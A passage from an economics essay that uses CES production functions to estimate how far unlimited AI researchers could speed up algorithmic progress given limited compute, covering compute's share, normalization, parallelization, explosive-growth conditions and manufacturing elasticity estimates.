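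Unlimited labor can double the speed of the ten-day project because its chips sit idle for five days while the researchers think. A laboratory with many projects would avoid this idle time by testing one idea while its researchers worked on the next. With the chips always busy, labor that merely prepared experiments faster would add nothing, as in the Leontief case. Labor would help only by making each experiment more informative or reducing the compute it needs. We therefore can't infer ρ from the fraction of a project's calendar time spent on test runs, and that fraction can be a poor guide to the ceiling as well.

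Economists often choose ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) when they model work as a set of complementary tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. In a January 2026 draft, they set σ at 0.5 and described this as a common choice in the literature on tasks.

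Weak links are less restrictive than perfect complements. In the simplest version of the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the tasks' outputs. Two tasks that each produce 1 give a total of one half, and making one task's output infinite doubles the total to 1. With ten such tasks, the total starts at one tenth. Making one task's output infinite raises the total by only 11%, while doing so for nine tasks raises it tenfold.

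## How the ceiling depends on compute's share

When ρ is negative, the height of the ceiling depends on both ρ and α. Forethought assumed α = 0.5 for every ceiling it calculated. Davidson described α as less important than ρ for his purposes, which is partly justified because the sign of ρ alone determines whether a ceiling exists, for any α between 0 and 1.

Taking logarithms of α^(1/ρ) gives

ln(ceiling) = ln α / ρ

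A 1% rise in α, such as from 0.5 to 0.505, therefore lowers the ceiling by about 1/|ρ| percent, which is 1% at ρ = −1, 5% at ρ = −0.2 and 10% at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 54 if α is 0.45 and 20 if α is 0.55, so even a modest error in estimating α can change the ceiling substantially.

The table shows the ceiling for a wider range of shares.

| ρ | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
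|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| −0.4 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| −0.2 | 412 | 32 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| −0.1 | 169,000 | 1,024 | 35 | 2.9 |

The weaker the complementarity between compute and labor, the more the ceiling depends on compute's share, α. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 divides the ceiling by 2.3 at ρ = −1, by 69 at ρ = −0.2 and by about 4,800 at ρ = −0.1. The exact value of α therefore matters little to someone who thinks compute and labor are strong complements, since the ceiling is low anyway. It matters much more to Davidson, who thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, raising α to 0.71 lowers the ceiling as much as doubling ρ to −0.4 does, and cutting α to 0.25 raises it as much as halving ρ to −0.1 does.

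AI laboratories pay high salaries and compete for chips, which would make little sense if either input's share were close to zero. This is evidence against values of α near 0 or 1, but it is compatible with both 0.3 and 0.7.

With a finite amount of labor, α can matter even more than ρ. The next table gives research effort with 1,000 times today's labor.

| ρ | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
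|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 32 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| −0.1 | 73 | 18 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 41 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 14 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

In the column for α = 0.5, moving from Cobb-Douglas to ρ = −0.4 reduces research effort by a factor of 6.5. In the row for ρ = −0.2, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces it by a factor of 11. Unlike ρ, α affects the gain from the first extra researcher.

Compute's share, α, also affects which values of ρ can be inferred from a judgment about the ceiling. Solving the ceiling formula for ρ gives ρ = ln α / ln(ceiling). Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and therefore rejects any ρ below −0.3. If α were 0.3, the same reasoning would rule out only values below −0.52, so the manufacturing figure of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 20, would not be ruled out. If α were 0.7, everything below about −0.15 would be ruled out.

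### Units and baselines

The weight on compute depends on the units of the inputs, so it can't go straight into the ceiling formula. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers, ρ is −0.2, and 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.5%. If the laboratory counts compute in single chips, the weight that fits these facts is 0.72. If it counts compute in thousands of chips, the weight is 0.39. Putting these weights into α^(1/ρ) gives ceilings of 5.3 and 115 for the same laboratory, when the real ceiling is 32.

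Embrey proves that changing the units can move the weight to any value between 0 and 1, except in the Cobb-Douglas case. In *Getting Normalization Right*, Cantore and Levine (2011) compare such weights to Newton's gravitational constant, whose numerical value depends on the units of mass, distance and time. Data cannot determine the weights unless the units are specified.

The ceiling itself doesn't depend on units. Let a be the raw weight on compute, K₀ and L₀ today's inputs in any units, and A a constant that sets the scale of output:

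F = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Differentiating ln F with respect to ln K gives compute's output elasticity, which at today's inputs is

s = aK₀^ρ / [aK₀^ρ + (1 − a)L₀^ρ]

As labor grows without bound, research effort approaches A × a^(1/ρ) × K₀, which is the same as A[aK₀^ρ]^(1/ρ). Dividing by today's effort cancels A and leaves

ceiling = {aK₀^ρ / [aK₀^ρ + (1 − a)L₀^ρ]}^(1/ρ) = s^(1/ρ)

If the laboratory starts counting compute in thousands of chips, K₀ and a both change, but s stays the same because it is a ratio of percentage changes. When both of today's inputs are set to 1, s equals α.

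Economists call this rescaling "normalization." *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond* (de La Grandville, 1989) introduced it to growth theory, and *Elasticity of Substitution and Growth* (Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou, 2001) gives a compact version for capital and labor. The second paper chooses a baseline amount of capital per worker, the output per worker there, and the rate at which one input can replace the other there without changing output. For each value of σ, it then solves for the weight and scale that reproduce this baseline. The resulting curves touch at one point and differ only in how sharply they bend away from it. Each column of the ceiling table is a family of this kind.

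Embrey points out that every CES function has a baseline, even if nobody chose one, and that the default baseline is one unit of each input. In the example, 0.72 is the compute share of a laboratory with one chip and one researcher.

The date of the baseline matters as well. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, fitted a normalized CES function to the American economy from 1953 to 1998. They used averages over the whole period as their baseline so that booms and recessions would roughly cancel out. A similar study of AI research would give compute's share in an average year of its sample, whereas the ceiling formula needs today's share. If α is the share at the old baseline and compute per unit of labor has since grown by a factor k, today's share s satisfies

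s/(1 − s) = α/(1 − α) × k^ρ

Suppose α was 0.5 at the baseline, ρ is −0.2 and compute per unit of labor has grown a hundredfold. Today's share is then 0.28, and the ceiling is 534 rather than 32. Because compute has become plentiful relative to labor, labor is the scarcer input and adding more of it achieves more. (Critics of the formula doubt that shares would still be about equal after such uneven growth.)

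Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, accepts normalization as a simple way to set the parameters when the data exist, but objects to claims that it isolates the effect of changing σ. Caution is reasonable here because the effect of ρ on the ceiling depends on the point at which compute's share is held constant. If the share is 0.5 today, moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling 32-fold, from 32 to 1,024. If the share was instead 0.5 at the old baseline in the previous example, the same move also changes today's share, and the ceiling rises about 25-fold, from 534 to 13,300.

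*Normalizing VES production functions* (del Río and Rebelo, 2026) shows that normalization also works for functions in which σ varies with the input mix. But today's σ and today's share are not enough to calculate a ceiling for those functions.

### Why compute's share is not a fraction of tasks

Forethought suggests thinking of α as the fraction of tasks that one input performs rather than the other. This is intuitive, but usually wrong. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks. Chips do a fraction β of them and researchers do the rest, and the tasks combine in a CES function. If the laboratory spreads each input evenly over its own tasks, each compute task gets K/β and each labor task gets L/(1 − β), so

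F = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute's share then satisfies

s/(1 − s) = β/(1 − β) × [(K/β) / (L/(1 − β))]^ρ

The square bracket compares compute per compute task with labor per labor task, in units where one unit of either input completes the same amount of its task. Compute's share equals its fraction of tasks only if the two amounts are equal or ρ is zero. Otherwise, when tasks are complements, the input with less per task has a larger share than its fraction of tasks.

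Two laboratories can have very different ceilings even if chips do half the tasks in both and ρ = −0.2 in both. If each compute task in the first laboratory gets 32 times as much input as each labor task, compute's share is 1/3 and the ceiling is 243. If each labor task in the second gets 32 times as much input as each compute task, compute's share is 2/3 and the ceiling is 7.6.

In some models, α is a literal fraction of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into a continuum of complementary tasks, and 1 − α is the fraction that only people can do. α rises as technology improves. But the paper models AI labor replacing human labor, and leaves a full account of compute's other roles, such as running experiments, to future research.

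In the formula for labor and research compute, AI systems that take over 90% of researchers' tasks add to L but do not make compute's share, α, equal to 0.9. Confusing the share of tasks automated with α would give a ceiling of 1.7 at ρ = −0.2 and wrongly suggest that automating research leaves almost no room to speed it up.

### Reading the share from a budget

The most direct way to measure compute's share would be to change a laboratory's compute and see how much its research effort changes. Budget data is easier to get, and under certain conditions it provides the same information.

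Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory would move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar was equally productive in both. At that point, 1% more compute costs $30 million and 1% more labor costs $20 million, so the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much research as the extra labor. If 1% more of both inputs adds 1% to research effort, compute contributes 0.6% and labor 0.4%. Compute's output elasticity is therefore 0.6, the same as its share of spending, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is 13.

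In general, if r is the price of a unit of compute and w the price of a unit of labor,

s = rK / (rK + wL)

GAMS's *Constant Elasticity of Substitution Functions*, a guide for people who build economic models with its software, uses the same formula to calculate capital's share from baseline prices and quantities.

The argument assumes that the laboratory minimizes costs, that research effort has constant returns to scale, and that the laboratory can buy as much of either input as it wants at the market price. The CES function for F has constant returns because the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work separately. The percentage by which 1% more compute speeds up progress must therefore be divided by λ to get compute's share. If λ is 0.8 and compute's share is 0.6, 1% more compute speeds up progress by only 0.48%. Using 0.48 as the share would give a ceiling on research effort of 39 instead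 of 13.

Compute's share should be measured as a fraction of spending on compute and labor, not of the company's revenue. Klump and colleagues make a similar distinction for capital. Under perfect competition, capital's weight equals its share of all income, but under imperfect competition they calculate the weight as capital's share of payments to capital and labor alone.

When chips are scarce, compute's share of spending understates its output elasticity. If the laboratory in the example wants more chips at the current price but its supplier has none to sell, an extra dollar's worth of chips might be worth two dollars to it. The correct calculation values compute at what it is worth to the laboratory, so the $3 billion of compute counts as $6 billion. Compute's share becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 13 to 4.2.

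A shortage of researchers has the opposite effect. If the laboratory can't find enough good researchers at the salaries it pays, and an extra one would be worth twice the salary, labor counts as $4 billion. Compute's share falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and the ceiling rises to 69. The same can happen if the laboratory has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, since that hire costs more than one salary. If chips and researchers are both worth twice their price, the two errors cancel and the budget gives the right share. The direction of the error depends on which input is harder to get, which the budget totals don't show.

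Laboratories may also fail to minimize costs for a time. They order data centers long before they use them, so this year's mix of spending partly reflects old forecasts. A laboratory that has just received a large delivery of chips may have more compute than its researchers can use well, and its budget would then overstate compute's share.

Compute's share also depends on which spending is counted as compute and which as labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which took labor's exponent from labor's 70% share of research spending, acknowledges that cognitive labor and human labor differ. It doubts that this should lower the figure, because AI systems could do some of the work that laboratories now pay for outside the wage bill. In an AI laboratory's budget, the chips that run AI coding agents appear as compute, but the agents' work belongs in L. If $500 million of the $3 billion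 compute budget paid for such agents, counting it as labor would lower compute's share from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 13 to 32.

### Headroom after labor has grown

Even a perfectly measured share goes out of date. If compute and labor are complements, compute becomes relatively scarcer as labor grows, and its share rises:

s(L) = α / [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]

The denominator is F^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ therefore gives

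s(L)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) / F

The left side is the headroom, which is the ceiling measured from the laboratory's new position. The right side is the original ceiling divided by the speedup so far. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute unchanged, the headroom shrinks as follows.

| Labor | Speedup so far | Compute's share | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 10× | 2.8 | 0.61 | 11.5 |
| 100× | 6.0 | 0.72 | 5.3 |
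| 1,000× | 10.4 | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000× | 23.6 | 0.94 | 1.4 |

After a tenfold increase in labor, the laboratory works 2.8 times as fast as before. It can speed up by at most another factor of 11.5, to 32 times its original speed.

A ceiling should therefore be stated with the date of the pace it is measured against. Suppose a forecaster waited until labor had grown tenfold, called the new pace 1 and kept α at 0.5. The formula would again give a ceiling of 32, but that would be 89 times the original pace rather than 32. A forecaster who reset the baseline every year without updating the share could keep finding room for a 32-fold speedup, however close the laboratory was to its limit.

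If compute grows too, its share rises more slowly, stays the same or falls. When both inputs grow tenfold, the share stays at 0.5. Research effort is then 10 times the original level, and the extra chips have raised the ceiling from 32 to 320 times that level, so the headroom is still 32.

How fast the share moves depends on ρ, so shifts in spending could in principle reveal ρ. The appendix to Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou gives the slope for capital's share of income, which translates to AI research as

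ds/d(ln L) = −ρ × s(1 − s)

If compute's share s is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, 1% more labor raises the share by only 0.05 percentage points. Doubling labor raises it from 0.50 to 0.53, but a temporary chip shortage or a round of pay rises could easily hide that change. A tenfold increase in labor would be more informative, raising the share to 0.56 if ρ is −0.1, 0.61 if ρ is −0.2, 0.72 if ρ is −0.4 and 0.91 if ρ is −1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the share would stay at 0.50. These predictions assume that spending is proportional to output elasticities both before and after the increase in labor.

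### Uncertainty about both parameters

If a forecaster is unsure about both α and ρ, the ceiling formula produces a very skewed distribution of ceilings. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and ρ is equally likely to be −0.1, −0.2 or −0.4, independently of α. The nine possible ceilings are then 2.4, 5.7, 5.9, 20, 32, 35, 412, 1,024 and 169,000.

The median of the nine ceilings is 32, but the mean is about 19,000. One case, with α = 0.3 and ρ = −0.1, accounts for 99% of the mean, and the other eight ceilings are all 1,024 or lower. The mean is a poor estimate of the expected ceiling because it is far from all nine values.

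Suppose compute's share, α, is 0.5 and ρ is equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0, the range that Forethought considers most likely. The median ceiling is then 1,024, but the mean is infinite because the ceiling rises so steeply as ρ approaches zero. The median is still very sensitive to compute's share. It rises to 169,000 if α is 0.3 and falls to 35 if α is 0.7.

The mean also depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster averages. Across the nine cases, the average speed is about 19,000 times today's. The forecaster could instead average the time a laboratory would need to finish what now takes a year of research. That time is about 11 days at a ceiling of 32, and it averages 35 days over the nine cases, which implies a speedup of only about 10. The same beliefs give such different results because slow cases dominate the average time, while fast cases dominate the average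 speed. The median avoids this problem because the median time and the median speed both come from the case with a ceiling of 32.

Much of this spread appears only with astronomical amounts of labor. With 1,000 times today's labor, the same nine combinations of α and ρ give speedups between 2.3 and 73, with a median of 10 and a mean of 19. The case with a ceiling of 169,000 reaches only 73, less than a thousandth of its limit.

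## From a ceiling on research effort to the pace of progress

The ceilings calculated so far apply to research effort, F. To get from effort to the pace of progress, Whitfill and Wu use their equation for algorithm quality, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. One measure of A is how little training a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A therefore rose 700-fold by this measure.

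Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithm quality, which is the pace of algorithmic progress:

(dA/dt)/A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ

If A and F both equal 1 today, θ is today's growth rate. For algorithms that improve threefold a year, θ is ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, constant effort keeps algorithms improving by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, the same effort produces half of today's growth rate once algorithms are four times as good. If the parallelization exponent, λ, is 0.5, so much work is duplicated that doubling research effort raises the pace by only 41%.

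### The ceiling on the pace

Raising the ceiling on research effort, α^(1/ρ), to the power λ gives the ceiling on the pace:

α^(λ/ρ)

With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and λ = 0.5, the ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of √32, or about 5.7, on the pace. The table shows the ceiling on the pace for other values of ρ and λ, with α still at 0.5.

| ρ | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
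| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 16 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 256 | 64 | 32 |

Halving λ lowers the ceiling on the pace exactly as much as doubling ρ does, so a forecaster who knows only that ceiling can't tell whether it comes from duplicated work or scarce compute.

Forethought treats the output of the CES function as the pace itself, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Davidson is also referring to the pace when he calls a maximum speed below 10 implausible. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold pace requires a hundredfold increase in effort, so his view would rule out any ρ below −0.15, not just those below −0.3.

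The effect of duplicated work also depends on where λ appears in the model. Whitfill and Wu apply it to all research effort. If it applied only to the number of researchers, unlimited labor would still remove the labor term, and the ceiling on the pace would stay at 32. Forethought uses a version of this in a rough calculation for a laboratory that gets 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. With Cobb-Douglas, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the extra researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold in total. Applying λ to all research effort would give only a 7.7-fold speedup. Forethought's version seems more realistic here, because thinking faster does not make a researcher duplicate a colleague's work.

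The pace could also have a limit unrelated to the amount of compute. In the discussion of Forethought's post, Davidson considered the possibility that experiments must run one after another and cannot be shortened past a certain point. He sketched a formula in which the pace eventually rises only with the logarithm of research inputs. He did not find it convincing, because it would imply that adding researchers in other sciences eventually becomes pointless, which he said had never happened in practice.

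### Overall AI progress

Forethought assumes that software and compute each supplied half of recent AI progress. If software then improves 32 times as fast and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 1 = 16.5

If compute stops growing, the factor is 16. With λ = 0.5, the software speedup is at most 5.7, and overall progress is at most 3.3 times as fast as before. These figures apply at the moment labor becomes unlimited. If the growing compute includes research compute, the ceiling rises afterwards.

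Software's share of progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process. The lowest estimate for the first stage of training the largest models is 2.5-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve between 2.5-fold and tenfold, software accounts for between about 38% and 60% of progress. At those shares, a 32-fold software speedup would make overall progress 13 to 20 times as fast.

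The calculation also assumes that software and compute contribute independently to progress. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from a few algorithmic changes that help more in larger training runs. In that case, some of the apparent software progress would disappear if training compute stopped growing.

Confusing overall progress with research effort can produce a large error in ρ. Suppose a forecaster thinks unlimited labor would make overall AI progress ten times as fast while compute keeps growing. If software's share of progress is one half, software must improve 19 times as fast. With λ = 0.5, that takes 361 times the research effort, which implies ρ = −0.12 when α is 0.5. Using 10 instead of 361 in the ceiling formula would give ρ = −0.3.

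### How long the faster pace lasts

Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate even though improvements get harder to find, because laboratories have kept adding researchers and chips. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithm quality and research effort have both tripled each year. A laboratory at its ceiling can't increase its effort, so if φ is below 1, its progress starts to slow.

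Suppose research effort jumps to S times today's level and stays there. The pace relative to today's is then S^λ × A^(φ − 1). It falls back to 1 when A^(1 − φ) = S^λ, which means that A has reached

S^(λ/(1 − φ))

With S = 32 and λ = φ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so algorithms become 32 times as good before the pace returns to today's level. The table shows this laboratory's progress over time, assuming that today's pace is a threefold improvement in algorithms a year.

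| Improvement in algorithms | Pace relative to today | Time taken | Time at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4× | 2.8 | 4 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.8 | 8 months | 25 months |
| 32× | 1.0 | 18 months | 38 months |
| 100× | 0.57 | 35 months | 50 months |

The laboratory begins at 5.7 times today's pace but averages only about twice today's pace over the first 18 months. Progress continues after that but keeps slowing. A competitor that kept adding researchers and chips, and whose algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, would catch up after about five years.

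A higher ceiling would increase the total gain but hardly extend the fast period. The time until the pace returns to today's level is (1 − S^(−λ)) / [(1 − φ)θ], which in this example stays below 22 months however large S is.

S^(λ/(1 − φ)) is an upper bound on how much algorithms can improve before the pace falls back to today's level, because research effort takes time to reach its ceiling. Suppose the laboratory starts with 1,000 times today's labor, and its labor then grows in proportion to the quality of its algorithms. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, research effort starts at 10 times today's level, below its ceiling of 32 times, and the pace starts at 3.2 times today's. The pace returns to today's level after a 16-fold improvement instead of a 32-fold one.

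### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu call growth explosive if the growth rate of A rises without limit while everything except the algorithms stays fixed. In their model, the supply of labor is

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. As algorithms improve, human labor becomes negligible and L grows in proportion to A. Whether growth is explosive then depends on σ.

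| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

If σ is above 1, research effort ends up proportional to A, which makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ + λ). When that exponent is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total. With an exponent of 1.2 and algorithms that initially improve threefold a year, A would become infinite after about four and a half years, though real algorithms would reach some limit first.

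If σ is 1, research effort is proportional to A^(1 − α), so a 1% rise in A raises effort by only about (1 − α)%, where 1 − α is labor's share. If σ is below 1, F^λ levels off as effort nears its ceiling. The growth rate of A can then keep rising only if A^(φ − 1) rises, which requires φ to be above 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because it would produce an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms don't exceed 1 either.

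The other two conditions are harder to rule out. The condition for substitutes is that λ/(1 − φ), which economists call the returns to research, exceeds 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts it at 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data, but calls this weak evidence because the method can't separate the effect of effort on progress from other links between the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the evidence on software inconclusive but argues for preparing for explosive growth anyway.

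Under Cobb-Douglas, an explosion requires the returns to research multiplied by labor's share to exceed 1. Forethought's median assumptions of λ = 0.6, φ = 0.75 and a labor share of one half give returns of 2.4 and a product of 1.2, slightly above the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a compute share of two thirds, which leaves labor one third and cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

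A σ below 1 rules out explosive growth in the long run but still allows progress to accelerate temporarily. For small changes, a CES function behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function with the current shares, so the pace keeps rising as long as the product of the returns to research and labor's current share exceeds 1. As labor grows, its share falls, which eventually ends the acceleration. With Forethought's median values and ρ = −0.2, a lab that starts with today's labor stops accelerating when its labor has grown about 5.4-fold. By then its pace has risen only about 4%, so most of any large speedup would have to come from a jump in labor at the start.

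### Epoch AI's tenfold limit

These results suggest how Epoch AI may have arrived at its claim that a σ of 0.7, measured in American manufacturing, would end a software takeoff within a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Davidson could not trace the figure, and Epoch AI's post gives no calculation, so the reconstruction below is a guess.

With σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is 0.5^(−0.7/0.3), or about 5. (Davidson's figure of 6 comes from rounding ρ to −0.4.) Raising 5 to the power λ/(1 − φ), the returns to research, gives the most that algorithms can improve before the pace falls back to today's level. Epoch AI had earlier judged a takeoff about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input, which suggests returns close to 1. The total improvement would then be about fivefold, well within Epoch AI's limit.

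The next table shows how the result changes with other estimates of the returns to research, and with Davidson's example of ρ = −0.2.

| Basis for the estimate | Returns to research | Total improvement, σ = 0.7 | Total improvement, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 3.8× | 17× |
| Rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 5.0× | 32× |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 9.6× | 128× |
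| Forethought's median assumptions | 2.4 | 48× | 4,096× |

Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. The estimate probably overstates the returns to research effort, because compute for experiments was also growing.

At σ = 0.7, the improvement stays below tenfold for returns of up to about 1.42, a range that includes every estimate in the table except Forethought's. Epoch AI wrote that a σ of 0.7 would make any software takeoff "fizzle out" before a tenfold improvement. That claim is too strong if "fizzle out" means falling back to today's pace, because Forethought's assumptions allow a 48-fold improvement. Even with returns of 1, lowering compute's share from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit to about 17-fold.

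The claim is better supported if "fizzle out" means that the pace stops accelerating. For a laboratory that starts with today's labor, with α = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, acceleration would end before algorithms were ten times as good if returns to research were below about 3.7. With Forethought's returns of 2.4, acceleration would end when algorithms were only 2.2 times as good.

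## Ceilings implied by elasticities measured in other industries

The σ of 0.7 in Epoch AI's argument measures how easily American factories replace workers with buildings and machines. Economists have published thousands of estimates of this capital-labor elasticity. Estimates for AI research itself are few and recent, so forecasters have used the factory figures, with compute in place of capital.

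### Measuring substitution in factories

Economists can learn almost nothing about σ from small increases in labor, so they look at how firms respond to prices instead. If σ is 0.4, then when wages rise 10%, a plant uses about 4% more capital per worker, and its spending on capital falls by about 6% relative to its spending on labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, the spending ratio would stay the same.

These elasticities are hard to measure because wages and technology change together. Suppose wages rise over a decade and firms install more machines per worker. Higher wages may have caused the change, or firms may have bought a new kind of machine that would have replaced workers at any wage. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a 1978 proof that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate the two explanations.

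*The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval 2018) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, by comparing places instead of years. Its main data come from the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 American plants every five years. Wages differ between commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, while machines cost about the same everywhere. If plants in high-wage zones spend less on capital relative to labor than plants in the same industry elsewhere, σ is below 1, and the size of the gap gives its value. The plant-level estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

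High-wage zones might also have more skilled workers or different technology, which would bias the estimate toward 1. Raval therefore repeated the analysis using only wage differences that probably arose outside the factories. For example, growth in other local industries forces factories to pay more, and people accept lower wages to live somewhere with a pleasant climate. The estimates still range from about 0.3 to 0.6.

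An industry can replace labor with capital more easily than a single plant can. When wages rise, plants with a lot of machinery gain a cost advantage and take customers from plants with many workers. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ for a plant + χ × ε

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if each uses only capital or only labor. The term ε measures how readily customers switch to cheaper products. Plants also buy materials, which dampens the switching and lowers the effective ε to about 2.9 on average in 1987. With χ at about 0.1 and a plant-level σ of 0.43, the industry's σ is 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68. Adding shifts between industries gives 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole in 1987. Oberfield and Raval summarize their results across years as a range of 0.5 to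 0.7.

In an AI laboratory, moving effort from compute-heavy projects to ones that mostly need thinking would be the counterpart of customers switching between plants. A laboratory that can do little of this is more like a single plant, so the lower figures are the better comparison.

### What the estimates imply for AI research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's post for Epoch AI took its elasticity of 0.7 from a 2014 version of Oberfield and Raval's study. That figure is now the top of the published range. When Oberfield and Raval allow for plants that open or close in response to wages, the range falls to 0.35 to 0.65, averaged across years. If the post's figure is wrong for manufacturing, it is probably too high, which would make substitution look easier than it is.

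Other estimates of σ for capital and labor vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a mean of 0.9. They attribute this high average to three problems. The first is publication bias. Researchers may discard a negative σ, for example, because it makes no economic sense, but publish an estimate that is too high by the same amount because it still looks plausible. The other two are that some studies rely on differences between countries, and some leave out the equation that describes how much capital firms choose to buy. After correcting for all three, they find a mean of 0.3.

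The drop from 0.9 to 0.3 therefore reflects both publication bias and the choice of which methods count as flawed. In an earlier working paper, Gechert, Havránek and colleagues named aggregated data, rather than differences between countries, as one of the three problems, and also arrived at 0.3, which is close to Raval's figures for single plants. But if a laboratory can shift effort between projects as an industry shifts production between plants, estimates that avoid aggregated data leave out some of the relevant substitution.

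The table shows the ceiling on research effort that each estimate implies. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected mean | 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 |
| Raval, single plants | 0.3 to 0.5 | −2.33 to −1 | 1.35 to 2 |
| Oberfield and Raval, all manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5.0 |
| Davidson's rounding of 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
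| Range quoted by Davidson | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.2 to −0.15 | 1.8 to 102 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected mean | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |

At a σ of 0.3, unlimited labor would speed up research by only 35%, and doubling today's labor would already speed it up by 25%. At a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is a 512-fold speedup. Economists' choice of corrections thus changes the ceiling by a factor of almost 400, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether factories resemble AI laboratories.

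Davidson writes that he was told economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he gives no source. These values correspond to elasticities of substitution of about 0.45 to 0.87, and he converts them to maximum speedups of roughly 2 to 100 times. The corrected mean elasticity of 0.3 lies below this range. Oberfield and Raval list several estimates above it, including one of 1.25 from differences in capital prices across countries and others of up to 1.6. An elasticity above 1 implies no ceiling.

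These ceilings apply to research effort. With a parallelization exponent λ of 0.5, the ceiling of 5.0 becomes a ceiling of 2.2 on the pace of progress.

### Imprecise estimates

Davidson lists his objections roughly from least to most important. The first is that the estimates are generally messy, because economists struggle to separate the effects of prices from those of other causes and have poor data on capital. He concludes that forecasters should put less weight on the estimates, and the spread in the table supports him.

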